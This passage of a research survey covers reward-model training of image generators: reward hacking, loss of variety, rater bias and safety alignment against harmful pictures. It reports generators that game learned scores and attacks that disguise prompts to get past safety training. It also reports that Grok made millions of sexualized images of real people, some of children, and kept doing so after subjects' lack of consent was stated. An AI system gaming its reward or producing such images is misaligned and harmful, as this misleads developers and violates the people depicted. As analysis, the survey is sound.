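| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

In the small model, adding ArtifactReward raised realism from 0.45 to 0.58 and lowered the aesthetic score from 0.61 to 0.55. Hong and colleagues expected this trade-off because the pictures had become less garish. So part of the aesthetic gain from HPS came from exaggerated color, which also made the pictures look less real. With ArtifactReward added, the small model kept about 70% of its aesthetic gain, but the larger one kept less than 30%.

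It is harder to say whether viewers lost anything. GPT-4o may be biased toward strong color, as HPS is, in which case the lower aesthetic score is no loss. But some people prefer a vivid poster to a believable one, and for them the correction makes the images worse. Human ratings could help distinguish these explanations, but a developer who adds two rewards together must still decide how much weight to give realism relative to beauty.

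HPS training also made the small model's pictures more realistic, despite the artifacts, but it made the larger model's less realistic. A flawed score can do more harm to a generator that is already better. *Correlated Proxies* defines reward hacking as leaving a model worse than it started, so only the larger model's loss of realism counts.

### Pictures that become alike

Training can also make a generator's pictures less varied. *DiverseGRPO* (2025) describes nearly identical characters seen from similar viewpoints. Each picture may look good by itself, so a person who asks for only one won't notice the change, and a score that rates pictures one at a time can't measure it.

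Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured this loss in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, using 3,200 prompts that ask for particular faces, art styles, layouts and lighting. They trained the generator FLUX.1 Dev on HPS with Flow-GRPO. HPS rose from 0.310 to 0.367, but a measure of art-style coverage fell from 0.179 to 0.044, and variation in photographic qualities fell from 0.408 to 0.168. The model still produced its usual look when prompts asked for black-and-white pictures or dark, moody lighting. The prompts had asked for variety explicitly, so the model had also become worse at following instructions.

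An image generator can lose variety even when its reward has no flaws. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss to the exponential formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Suppose ten pictures start out equally likely, and one deserves a score 0.1 higher than the other nine. When the penalty's weight, β, is 0.1, that picture's share rises from 10% to 23%. At β = 0.01, it rises above 99.9%, although the other nine are almost as good. With no penalty, the best policy always produces the highest-scoring picture. In the paper's experiments, training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore cut the average difference between pairs of pictures from 0.65 to 0.38, on a scale where identical pictures score 0.

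### Prompts with different ceilings

Some prompts allow higher scores than others. In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) generated 50 pictures for each of 20 prompts and found that both the range of scores and the highest score varied between prompts. They argue that ignoring these differences causes reward hacking.

Many methods minimize a loss of the form

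C − (weighted sum of the picture's scores),

where C is one target for all prompts. Imagine that C is 1, that the best acceptable picture of a coral reef scores 0.95, and that the best acceptable picture of a gray pebble scores 0.6. Training keeps pushing the pebble's score past 0.6, which by assumption no acceptable picture can reach. The only way to go higher is to exploit the score's errors, perhaps by adding color that nobody requested.

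A higher score always lowers this loss, however good the picture already is. The constant C doesn't cause this problem, since it has no effect on the direction of training. Ba and colleagues instead give every prompt its own targets. They generate 50 pictures per prompt in advance and keep those that no other picture matches or beats on every score. Training then reduces the squared distance between new pictures' scores and these targets, so the training signal weakens as a picture's scores approach them. Their full method also removes scores when training on them begins to spoil the pictures, and later draws new targets from the model as it improves.

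Ten annotators preferred the full method's pictures 76% of the time over the untrained model's, and 80% of the time over those from a weighted sum of four scores. But the separate ceilings may explain little of that success. The share of pictures that beat the untrained model's on all four scores was 13.4% with the weighted sum, 13.7% with a simple version that had a separate ceiling for each prompt, and 17.1% with the full method. The best of 50 pictures is also only a rough estimate of a ceiling, because it depends on what the untrained model happens to produce.

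### What the remedies fix

The usual safeguard is a KL penalty, which protects picture quality better than variety. Liu and colleagues' GenEval runs reached the same accuracy with and without the penalty, but the DeQA quality score fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. However, Liang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models*, found that runs with and without the penalty showed similar reward hacking once they reached similar rewards, so the penalty mainly slowed the hacking.

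Liang and colleagues judged this by the pictures' appearance, while Liu and colleagues measured quality at equal reward, which is stronger evidence that the penalty can help. Hacking also depends on the penalty's strength, β. In *DeRaDiff* (2026), versions of SDXL trained with β at 250, 500 and 750 showed severe, moderate and mild hacking, respectively. Even with a well-chosen penalty, Liu and colleagues saw occasional hacking on certain prompts.

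Liu and colleagues' sample pictures also stayed varied under the penalty, but Liu, Li and colleagues found that their penalty raised the average difference between pictures only from 0.38 to 0.40, far below the original 0.65. The penalty is an average over pictures the model still produces, so once a kind of picture stops appearing, the penalty does nothing to bring it back.

A KL penalty also slows learning on pictures whose high scores are deserved. In *GARDO*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) therefore apply the penalty only to the roughly 10% of pictures that the training reward ranks far above two other scores, and they report that this is enough to prevent hacking. The method depends on the other scores ranking flawed pictures lower than the training reward does, but one of the two is an aesthetic score. On Hong and colleagues' pairs, that kind of score rated the broken picture higher 58%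 of the time.

Stopping early or rolling back limits the damage if somebody notices it in time, but neither fixes the flaw in the score. A better reward model doesn't necessarily delay the damage. *DiT-Reward* (2026) compares a new reward model with HPSv3 and reports visible artifacts at a similar stage with both, around step 1,020. Ba and colleagues automated the monitoring by having GPT-4o inspect sample images every 100 steps, at 1.5 cents per inspection. It agreed with human experts on 90.5% of 200 test samples. In a run with four scores, it found oversaturation and vertical stripes at step 200, removed HPS and returned to step 100. At step 600 it found blurred, pixelated textures and removed CLIP.

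Training on several rewards at once works when one reward measures what another doesn't. Liang and colleagues found that training on GenEval alone led to missing backgrounds, and that adding HPS brought back richer scenes. With long enough training, the model could still come to rely mainly on the shortcuts. When Chen and colleagues added CLIP to HPS, only some of the variety returned, with style coverage rising from 0.044 to 0.133, compared with 0.179 originally. Hong and colleagues combined HPS with a detector, but the model still produced broken objects because neither reward reliably penalizes them.

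ArtifactReward addresses that gap, and it improved realism on WISE in every combination tested. But it is also a learned score, and it got 39 of the 202 pairs wrong. A long enough run could presumably produce more pictures that ArtifactReward wrongly rates as clean. Because it rates one picture at a time, it can't detect a loss of variety.

Protecting variety requires a reward that compares pictures with one another. Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, adjust each picture's reward based on all the pictures generated for the same prompt. One version lowers a picture's reward if it closely resembles the others. On object placement and text rendering, the method produced up to 29% more diversity than KL-penalized training at the same reward, and some versions increased training time by only 1 to 7%.

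Another approach, DDRL, measures the KL divergence in the opposite direction, averaging over real pictures instead of generated ones. The model is therefore still penalized when it stops producing a kind of picture that appears in the real collection. This protects the variety in the chosen collection, but it also preserves the collection's imbalances. The survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) reports that developers tested DDRL in more than a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations.

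## Whose taste does an image reward model encode?

A reward model can predict its raters' choices well and still be a poor guide for many of the generator's users. Suppose someone designing a poster about insomnia asks for a dim, blurred bedroom in sickly colors. A generator trained on a preference score may return a crisp, warmly lit bedroom, which most raters would probably like better. A more accurate score could penalize warped limbs, but it wouldn't help this user, whose request differs from the raters' taste.

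Askell and colleagues define a helpful chat assistant as one that attempts the task and asks for missing details. Most image generators can't ask, so they have to guess whatever the prompt leaves open. The blur in the insomnia prompt is part of the task, not a detail left open, so the bleak picture is the helpful one by this definition. HPSv2 learned the opposite priority because its annotators' instructions put a clean picture ahead of a faithful one.

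### Asking for an ugly picture

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression*, tested what happens when a prompt conflicts with the raters' taste. They took 300 ordinary captions and had a language model rewrite each one to request two to four qualities that annotation guidelines usually treat as bad, such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a negative mood. Generators then made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A large vision-language model, whose ratings agreed closely with people's, judged which picture fit the rewritten prompt better. The table shows how often each score agreed with that judge when computed with the rewritten prompt.

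| Score | Agreement with the judge (%) |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 |
| CLIP | 91.3 |
| PickScore | 85.1 |
| ImageReward | 76.2 |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 |

BLIP and CLIP measure only how well a picture matches a text, and several of the reward models started from one of them. Both handled the prompts without trouble, so preference training probably caused the low scores of the reward models that ranked below them. HPSv3, which predicted human choices best in Ma and colleagues' comparison, scored below chance. PickScore did much better, perhaps because it learned from people judging pictures they had requested themselves.

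Training a generator on such scores can give it the same problem. In about 64% of cases, the picture that DanceFlux, a version of Flux Dev trained further on HPSv2.1 and CLIP, made from the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its picture from the plain caption did. DanceFlux also struggled with unhappy faces. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLIP rated its happy faces 0.61 for showing the requested emotion but its angry ones only 0.27, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 on both. The effect was weaker in a version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained on PickScore. It made prettier pictures than the original model when asked for ugly ones, but the judge didn't rate significantly fewer of its pictures as successful.

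Guo and colleagues also tested real photographs whose blur, grain or odd exposure looked deliberate. For each of 2,928 photographs, they generated a clean picture of the same subject from a prompt that left out the style. They then scored both against a prompt that requested the style. HPSv3 rated the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, on a scale of roughly 0 to 15.

Famous art also scored badly. HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* 5.23, while highly rated AI pictures get 10 to 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which would have ranked tenth of twelve on HPSv3's leaderboard of image generators in August 2025. This is weaker evidence than the photograph test. Reward models learn from comparisons between pictures for the same prompt, so a painting's score isn't strictly comparable to that of a generated picture of something else.

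### The LAION predictor

A rater's taste can shape a generator before any preference training begins. LAION, a nonprofit that publishes open datasets, selected training data using its aesthetic predictor, which scores pictures from 1 to 10. Stability AI trained the first versions of Stable Diffusion on that data. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) audited the predictor on that dataset of about 1.2 billion pictures and on two art collections. They looked mainly at which pictures score at least 6.5, a common threshold for high quality. Only about 625,000 pictures in the dataset reach it.

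Pictures whose captions mention women passed the threshold more often than expected by chance, and those mentioning men or LGBTQ+ people passed less often. The high-scoring set has 15,706 captions with "woman" or "women", 102 with "gay" and none with "non-binary". Captions mentioning Christians, Hindus or Buddhists were overrepresented, and those mentioning Jews or Muslims were underrepresented. Captions mentioning Asian or African people did better than those mentioning Europeans, so not every result favored the West. This difference may be because captions rarely mention that someone is white.

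Of 249,351 works from the Metropolitan Museum of Art, only 177 scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints, but none of the 13,054 works in the Islamic department or the 6,191 from Africa, Oceania and the ancient Americas. Medium explains part of this gap, because the predictor gives higher scores to flat, realistic pictures. Only one of the 37,709 items in European sculpture and decorative arts reached 6.5. But scores also differed sharply between painters. On WikiArt, an online art encyclopedia, 208 of 214 works by Édouard Cortès, who painted Paris street scenes, reached 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso.

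Taylor and colleagues traced these tastes to three sets of ratings. The largest came from an English-language photography contest website. Fifty volunteers from AI art communities supplied 87% of the second set, and 18 volunteers supplied all of the third. LAION's founder gave each set equal weight because the results suited his "subjective taste". The contest photographs had about 210 votes each, and the researchers who first collected this data had found that photographs voters disagreed about tended to be unconventional. Training on the average vote discarded the information about how much voters disagreed.

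### Attractive faces

Raters can also confuse the quality of a picture with the appeal of the person in it. In *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026) asked 47 people to rank sets of four faces. They told participants that AI had generated every face, although half were real photographs. One version of the instructions asked participants to rank the faces by image quality, and the other by aesthetic preference. Participants also rated each face's attractiveness from 0 to 100.

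The analysis compared only the two real photographs in each set, so that generator errors couldn't affect the result. Under both instructions, people tended to give the higher rank to the face they found more attractive. The tendency was weaker when the instructions were about quality, so their wording can reduce the bias but doesn't remove it.

Public leaderboards rank generators by such choices, using the Elo rating system from chess. Mannering and colleagues simulated such a leaderboard with their participants' rankings. When attractive AI faces (average rating 68) were compared with less attractive real photographs (34), the AI faces led by 124 points, equivalent to winning about two in three comparisons. When the real faces were more attractive, they led by only 12 points, but the difference in attractiveness was also much smaller in that test. A developer could therefore rank higher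 by generating more attractive people.

Reward models show the same bias. The researchers edited 40 facial attributes one at a time in 100 photographs and measured how each edit changed the scores. Attractiveness had the strongest correlation of any attribute with PickScore (0.64), HPSv2.1 (0.68) and HPSv3 (0.52). It ranked fourth for ImageReward (0.30), whose annotators had rated fidelity before ranking the pictures. CLIP, which learned from captions instead of preferences, showed no such pattern.

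A reward model's taste can override the prompt. Mannering and colleagues prompted the generator PixArt-α with "a photo of an unattractive face" and then adjusted its starting noise to raise the image's score from the reward model HPSv2.1. A separate classifier's estimate of attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. HPSv2.1 received the prompt as input and still gave higher scores to pictures that contradicted it.

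### Changing who is in the picture

*Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique to study sexualization and race. The technique changes only a picture's starting noise, not the generator's weights. In the first experiment, prompts named a person's race and gender along with an ordinary activity, such as holding a cellphone. Raising PickScore increased the share of pictures that a classifier flagged as sexual by an average of 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The optimized pictures included nudity and sexualized poses that nobody had requested.

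In the second experiment, the prompts named an occupation but no race or gender. The researchers searched for starting noise that made a generator draw, for example, an Asian woman when asked for a doctor, and then optimized that noise for a reward model. A classifier compared each face with photographs of people who had stated their own race. Among pictures that initially showed a non-White person, 89% showed a White person after optimization for HPS, 76% after optimization for ImageReward and 36% after optimization for CLIP. Pictures that initially showed a White person overwhelmingly still did after optimization.

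Some of this drift may come from the generators, because unusual starting noise could easily slip back toward a generator's default. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, Dinkar, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied two generators without optimizing any reward and found that 86.5% of the people depicted had lighter skin. But the large differences between rewards show that the score matters too. Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored sets of existing pictures that differed mainly in the subject's race or gender. HPS and ImageReward ranked White subjects highest on average, even when the prompt was an insult such as "dishonest". These experiments changed one picture at a time, so they don't show how far a full training run would shift a generator.

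### Why averaging can fail

More representative raters would reduce some of these biases. But even a fair sample of people can have preferences that no single score can represent. For example, three raters might compare an oil painting (A), a photograph (B) and a cartoon (C) of a lighthouse. If the first ranks them ABC, the second BCA and the third CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

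Majority preferences can form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox, in which one majority prefers image A to B, another prefers B to C, and a third prefers C to A. A score that agreed with all three would need r(A) > r(B), r(B) > r(C) and r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) shows that no reward model can capture such a cycle.

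*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) explains the obstacle in terms of score differences. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a two-to-one majority means a difference of log 2, or about 0.69. Going around the cycle adds up three such differences:

[r(A) − r(B)] + [r(B) − r(C)] + [r(C) − r(A)] = 0.69 + 0.69 + 0.69 = 2.08.

But every score on the left appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so the sum must be zero. The best fit gives all three pictures the same score and predicts a 50% chance for every pair.

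### A contest between generators

One response is to drop the score and work with the chances of winning directly. Hu, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Towards General Preference Alignment*, treat training as a game in which two policies each draw a picture for the same prompt. The trained policy π tries to maximize

P(π's picture beats ρ's picture) − τ KL(π, ref) + τ KL(ρ, ref),

while its rival ρ tries to minimize it. Here τ plays the role of β in the usual KL penalty. At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing its policy alone.

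In the lighthouse example, a policy that always draws the painting loses two times in three to a rival that always draws the cartoon. A policy that draws each of the three pictures a third of the time can't lose on average to any rival, and it is the equilibrium if we ignore the KL terms. Training on the three equal scores would leave the reference model's mixture unchanged, even if 80% of its pictures were paintings.

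The game handles cycles well, but it doesn't protect minority preferences. If 60% of raters prefer A to B and 40% prefer B to A, the best policy without a KL penalty always draws A. Even the equal mixture of lighthouses gives each rater their favorite only a third of the time, because the policy has no information about who is asking.

Hu and colleagues' practical version, Diff.-NPO, generates eight pictures per prompt, labels the best and the worst, and trains on that pair with a loss like Diffusion-DPO's. It differs mainly in measuring improvement against a blend of the reference model and the policy's own previous version. On Pick-a-Pic prompts, its pictures beat those of the original Stable Diffusion 1.5 in 78% of comparisons on average, compared with 75% for an online version of Diffusion-DPO. Hu and colleagues judged these comparisons with five automatic scores, and used the average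 ranking from the same scores to choose the training pairs. An average ranking puts the eight pictures in a single order, so no cycle could appear among them. The experiments show that the training method works, but they don't test its advantage when people's preferences form a cycle.

### A score for each user

Another response is to stop looking for one taste. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, start from about 512 visual attributes, covering such things as style, color and mood, and compress them into 50 dimensions. A shared network scores every picture on each dimension, and a user's reward is a weighted sum of those scores:

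r(picture) = λ₁s₁ + λ₂s₂ + … + λ₅₀s₅₀.

Only the weights differ between users, so muted colors might raise the reward for one person and lower it for another. The method fits the weights to a user's past choices with the Bradley-Terry model and pulls them toward the average user's weights, which helps when someone has made few choices. To generate a picture, it adjusts the starting noise to raise that user's reward, so all users can share one generator.

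For 631 Pick-a-Pic users, separate weights for each user predicted 77% of held-out choices, compared with about 70% for one shared set of weights. The language model GPT-5.5, rather than the users, judged the new pictures. Given a profile of each user's earlier choices, it picked the personalized pictures over ordinary ones 63% of the time. General quality scores barely changed, so the personalized pictures probably fit individual tastes better rather than being prettier overall.

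A personal score can still override a prompt. Someone who usually likes bright pictures may need a bleak poster, but weights fitted to their past choices would push it toward brightness. Bai and colleagues also warn that the weights may reveal sensitive information and that personalization may reinforce a user's biases.

### The case for a shared default

A prompt like "a lighthouse at dusk" leaves almost everything to the generator, so the generator needs some default. A new user has no history to personalize from, but most people don't want blurred faces or muddy colors. A score that reflects what many people like therefore seems a reasonable place to start.

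Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*, provide some support for this view. They collected about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures, with 15 people rating each picture, and used them to train a personalized reward model. The model correctly predicted 66.3% of choices between two pictures for people it hadn't seen in training, hardly better than HPSv3's 64.3%. On pairs where people disagreed, it was right only 55% of the time for people it hadn't seen and 61% for those it had.

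The researchers then used the model to rewrite prompts for six of their raters, who compared the resulting pictures without knowing how each was made. Pictures tailored to the viewer's own taste had an Elo rating of 1065, compared with 1038 for those tailored to someone else's taste and 1016 for the original pictures. Nearly half of the improvement therefore came from tastes these viewers shared. But pictures optimized for HPSv3 scored only 959, below the originals, so even if people share some tastes, optimizing for a popular score may not be a safe way to satisfy them.

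Guo and colleagues accept that a generator may follow general taste by default, as long as it obeys an explicit request for something else. They point to Google's Nano Banana, which made conventionally attractive pictures from the plain captions and followed the requests for ugly ones far better than DanceFlux did. If a generator can do both, a person who wants blur instead of the default sharp focus only has to add a few words to the prompt.

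This defense is much weaker when the default concerns people. Someone who asks for "a doctor" may not care about the doctor's race and so has no reason to correct a generator that always draws a White one. The harm falls mostly on people who never see the prompt. Mannering and colleagues propose that a score should depend on attractiveness only when the prompt mentions it. They estimate each face's attractiveness and adjust the score to cancel its influence. On pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5, this cut the correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores from 0.33 to 0.09. The correction is easy to apply, but somebody must first identify the bias and train a model to measure it. Here, that model learned what counts as attractive from the labels in a dataset of celebrity photographs.

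## Can preference training stop an image generator from making harmful pictures?

Preference training can make an image generator much less likely to draw nudity or gore, but it doesn't provide information about whether a real person agreed to appear in a picture. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* says a safe model should refuse or alter prompts for disallowed content. Unlike a chat assistant, an image generator by itself can't refuse in words. It turns every prompt into a picture, so its trainers must decide which picture should replace the harmful one.

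A picture can also harm the person it shows as soon as it exists, and that person is usually not the user. By contrast, many dangers of a chat reply, such as instructions for a bomb, depend on what the user does after reading it.

### Harm that isn't visible

Viewers can recognize a severed limb or a sexual scene from the picture alone, but other harms depend on facts outside it. A realistic image of a flooded street may illustrate a novel, or it may start a panic if somebody presents it as news. A picture of a woman in a bikini may be harmless if she is fictional or posed for it, but abusive if someone made it from her photograph without asking her.

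Preference data tends to cover only harm that is visible in the image itself. For the dataset of about 100,000 pairs in *A Benchmark for Text-to-Image Alignment and Kernelized Direct Preference Optimization*, Prasad, Borah and colleagues (2025) included hateful content only if people could identify it without the prompt.

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in real photographs or put them in bikinis. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, and they estimate that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that there were about 3 million sexualized images in total, including 23,000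 of children.

Both estimates rest on what the pictures show. The center counted sexual positions, revealing clothing such as swimwear, and fluids meant to look sexual. That is enough to condemn the pictures of children, who can't consent to them, but not the pictures of adults, who may have consented. According to Newswav's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*, the center did not analyze the original photographs or the prompts, so it couldn't tell whether the people shown had consented. One woman said she hadn't, writing "I didn't give you my permission" about a picture of her.

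### Choosing the replacement

For visible harm, developers can build preference pairs without asking anyone to look at disturbing pictures. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) started with 723 harmful concepts in seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and illegal activity. A language model wrote short captions around each concept, then rewrote each caption to remove the harm while changing as little else as possible. The image generator to be trained then generated an image from each version. The resulting dataset, CoProV2, has 23,690 pairs of prompts, 15,690 of them used for training.

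AlignGuard always prefers the picture from the rewritten caption. Let s(x | p) be the Diffusion-DPO improvement in denoising picture x when the prompt is p. The loss has two parts:

−log σ( β [s(safe | harmful prompt) − s(harmful | harmful prompt)] )

−log σ( β [s(safe | safe prompt) − s(harmful | safe prompt)] ).

The first part of the method trains the model to answer a harmful prompt with the safe picture, which means ignoring some of what the user wrote. The second part links the safe picture to its own prompt, so that the model doesn't learn to ignore prompts in general. Without the second part, 16% of pictures from harmful test prompts were unsafe, compared with 7% for the full method, and image quality was also lower.

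An object such as a kitchen knife can be harmless in one scene and part of an assault in another. Liu and colleagues thought one set of changes to the model would not easily handle this variety, so they trained a separate adapter, a set of small add-on matrices, for each of seven categories of harm. To merge the adapters, they ran 100 harmful prompts through each one. For each neuron, they recorded which adapter responded most strongly to each prompt, then copied the neuron's weights from the adapter that did so most often. The merged adapter left between 4% and 9% of pictures unsafe in each category, compared with 16% to 22% for a single adapter trained on all the categories.

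On Stable Diffusion 1.5, AlignGuard cut the share of unsafe pictures from 51% to 7% on CoProV2's test prompts, and from 36% to 11% on a separate set of prompts written by people. Two automatic classifiers judged which pictures were unsafe. Fréchet inception distance (FID), the usual measure of image quality, compares the overall statistics of generated and real pictures, and lower is better. FID rose only slightly, from 69.8 to 71.0. On SDXL, the unsafe share fell from 49% to 9%, but FID rose from 68.9 to 75.2. Larger adapters reduced the unsafe share further but also raised FID more. Quadrupling their size on Stable Diffusion 1.5 brought the unsafe share down to 3% and raised FID to 77.7.

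Liu and colleagues also tried preferred pictures that looked more like a refusal. Training toward a black image left 21% of pictures unsafe and raised FID to 85.4. Training toward a warning sign left 16% unsafe, with an FID of 70.0. A safe picture similar to the unsafe one probably works better because the two differ mainly in the harmful details, so training targets those details. But the comparison put the warning sign at a disadvantage because the researchers placed it on top of an unsafe picture, so the preferred example could still contain some harmful content.

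Silent replacement also has a drawback, since the user gets a different picture without an explanation. The instructions for rewriting captions asked for a "very positive statement", even if it reversed the original meaning. The paper's examples of harmful prompts include bullies surrounding a terrified girl and angry workers fighting police. Someone making an anti-bullying leaflet or a history textbook could have good reason to request such pictures. Choosing the preferred picture therefore involves deciding which subjects people may depict, and here a language model made much of that decision by rewriting captions.

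### Changing how the model reads a prompt

Another approach leaves the drawing part of the generator alone. Before denoising begins, a *text encoder* converts the prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that guides the picture. Hu, Jiang and Gong (2025), in *SafeText*, retrain only this encoder, using 30,000 safe prompts and 30,000 unsafe ones. They minimize

average change for safe prompts − λ × average change for unsafe prompts.

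For safe prompts, the change is measured as the ordinary distance between the old and new embeddings. For unsafe prompts, it depends on the angle between them and is greatest when they are perpendicular. Direction matters more than length for removing nudity. Rotating the embeddings removed 99.3% of detected nudity, while moving them the same distance by lengthening them removed 35.7%.

SafeText uses no preference pairs or pictures in training. It moves the embeddings of unsafe prompts away from their original values without specifying new ones, so developers don't choose what picture replaces the harmful one. AlignGuard gives them more control over the replacement, but they have to generate a suitable picture for every training prompt.

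On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SafeText reduced the number of exposed body parts by at least 98.7% on four sets of ordinary unsafe prompts. It did almost as well against three attacks that disguise such prompts. It also changed the pictures for safe prompts much less than six other methods did. On a measure of visual difference where identical pictures score 0, SafeText scored about 0.21, while the others scored at least 0.50.

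These results don't show which of the two methods is better, because AlignGuard was not among the six and SafeText targets only sexual content. Their FID scores also measure different things, because Hu and colleagues compare the new model's pictures with the original model's.

### What the usual quality measures miss

A safety-trained generator can make attractive pictures and still get ordinary requests wrong. FID doesn't take the prompt into account, so it can't detect that a realistic picture shows two dogs when the user asked for three. CLIPScore, another common measure, compares the whole picture with the whole prompt, but it is poor at detecting wrong counts and misplaced colors.

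Yousaf, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) checked such details with the TIFA benchmark in *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*. They generated pictures for 4,081 harmless prompts, then had a vision-language model answer 25,829 questions about the pictures, such as how many objects one contained or what color they were. All eight existing safety methods they tested on Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored below the original model. The table gives the results for three of these methods and for SAGE, their own method. Attack success is the average share of sexual or disguised prompts that still produced nudity.

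| Model | FID (lower is better) | CLIPScore | TIFA accuracy (%) | Attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 17.2 | 26.5 | 76.3 | 67.6 |
| RECE | 17.5 | 26.0 | 74.8 | 18.1 |
| DES | 16.2 | 25.5 | 71.6 | 1.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 20.7 | 23.9 | 63.1 | 0.4 |
| SAGE | 15.9 | 26.4 | 75.4 | 1.2 |

DES, which retrains the text encoder, shows the problem most clearly. Its FID improved while its TIFA accuracy fell by 4.7 points. Accuracy on questions about food fell from 84.1% to 71.1%, although DES's CLIPScore for food prompts was about the same as for other categories. A developer who looked only at FID and CLIPScore could easily conclude that the safety training had barely harmed the model's output.

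Yousaf and colleagues trace these losses to the arrangement of prompts in the text encoder. In the original model, "three golden retrievers" lies close to "three dogs" and far from "cat". Safety training can squeeze embeddings together and change which ones are neighbors, so the generator has less information to separate similar requests. They measured the squeezing with

spread = average squared distance of the embeddings from their mean.

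DES reduced the overall spread to 80% of its original value, and AdvUnlearn reduced it to 72%. Under DES, the spread of food prompts shrank the most, to 68%, and their accuracy had one of the largest losses. This is only a correlation, but SAGE tests the link more directly by adding penalties to DES for reducing the spread and for disturbing the similarities between neighboring prompts. TIFA accuracy recovered to 75.4% while attack success barely changed, so much of DES's accuracy loss was avoidable.

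AlignGuard trains the denoising network, so this explanation doesn't directly apply to it, but it also lost accuracy. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, its TIFA score fell from 79.1% to 75.9%. Attacks still succeeded 36.5% of the time on average, compared with 12.2% for SAGE, which had a similar TIFA score. But Yousaf and colleagues made this comparison only on sexual content, SAGE's specialty, while AlignGuard also covers six other categories. Liu and colleagues had reported success rates of only 7% to 12% for four kinds of attack on AlignGuard with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Their attacks started from CoProV2's test prompts, which resemble the training prompts, so those figures probably understate how often attacks that start from other prompts would succeed.

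Yousaf and colleagues did not test SafeText. It changed pictures far less than AdvUnlearn did in Hu and colleagues' comparison, which suggests that it would lose less accuracy. But SafeText also tries to hold each safe prompt in place separately, and Yousaf and colleagues argue that this doesn't preserve the relationships between prompts. Measuring how much accuracy it loses would require a test like TIFA.

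### Why providers need more than training

Even a large reduction leaves many harmful pictures when a service has millions of users. A model that produces an unsafe picture for 7% of harmful prompts would produce 70,000 from a million such prompts. A filter that catches 90% of those would leave 7,000, and probably more in practice, because a disguised prompt may produce a picture that the filter also misses.

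Commercial services already screen prompts with lists of banned words or language models, and some check finished pictures with classifiers. These filters also let the service refuse in words, which the generator can't do by itself. But anyone who downloads an open model can switch the filters off. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend merging the safety adapter into an open model's weights before release, and adding a separate filter when a company hosts the model itself. Changes to the weights may not last either. Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Backfires* that later fine-tuning can bring suppressed content back, even when the new training pictures are harmless.

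Consent is a different problem because more pairs of pictures won't tell the image generator whether the person pictured agreed. Suppose a dataset contains ten requests to edit a photograph of a woman to show her in a bikini, and three of the women agreed. The labels prefer the edited picture in those three cases and the original photograph in the other seven. If nothing in the input separates the cases, the best fit gives the edited picture a 30% chance of being preferred in all ten. Real photographs do differ, so the generator might learn that professional lighting often goes with consent. It would then wrongly favor the edit when a stranger had copied a professional model's studio portrait without her consent.

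Preference training could still teach a system to respect consent when the input says whether the subject consents. Grok sometimes failed even at this easier task. In Reuters' *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times*, nine reporters tested the chatbot after X announced new restrictions. It still sexualized people in some pictures after the reporters warned that the subjects did not consent. Better training might have prevented that, but most people who make abusive pictures won't give such a warning, and they can easily lie about consent.

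A service that wants to allow consensual photo edits or voice cloning therefore has to check whose image or voice is being used and whether that person agreed. X's first restriction limited image generation on the site to paying users but checked neither of these things. AI Forensics' *Grok Unleashed* found that verified users' share of generations rose from 22% to virtually all. Knowing who made a request may help investigators afterward, but it doesn't show that the person in the picture agreed.

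X then blocked its public Grok account from editing real people into revealing clothing such as bikinis. The ban applies whether or not the person pictured consents, so it also covers people who want to edit pictures of themselves. Conger and colleagues found that Grok still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits after the ban. The type of clothing is easy to check in an image, but it is only a proxy for what the women objected to.

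A service that can't verify consent still needs a default. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) reports that Virginia and Oregon sued Musk's companies on November 23, 2026. Virginia alleges that the companies left out standard safeguards and that Grok's published instructions included "assume good intent". The company behind Grok says it tightened protections promptly after "bad actors" misused the tool. For sexualized edits of real people, the opposite assumption seems safer, because a mistaken approval harms someone who never had a chance to object, while a mistaken refusal denies the user one picture.

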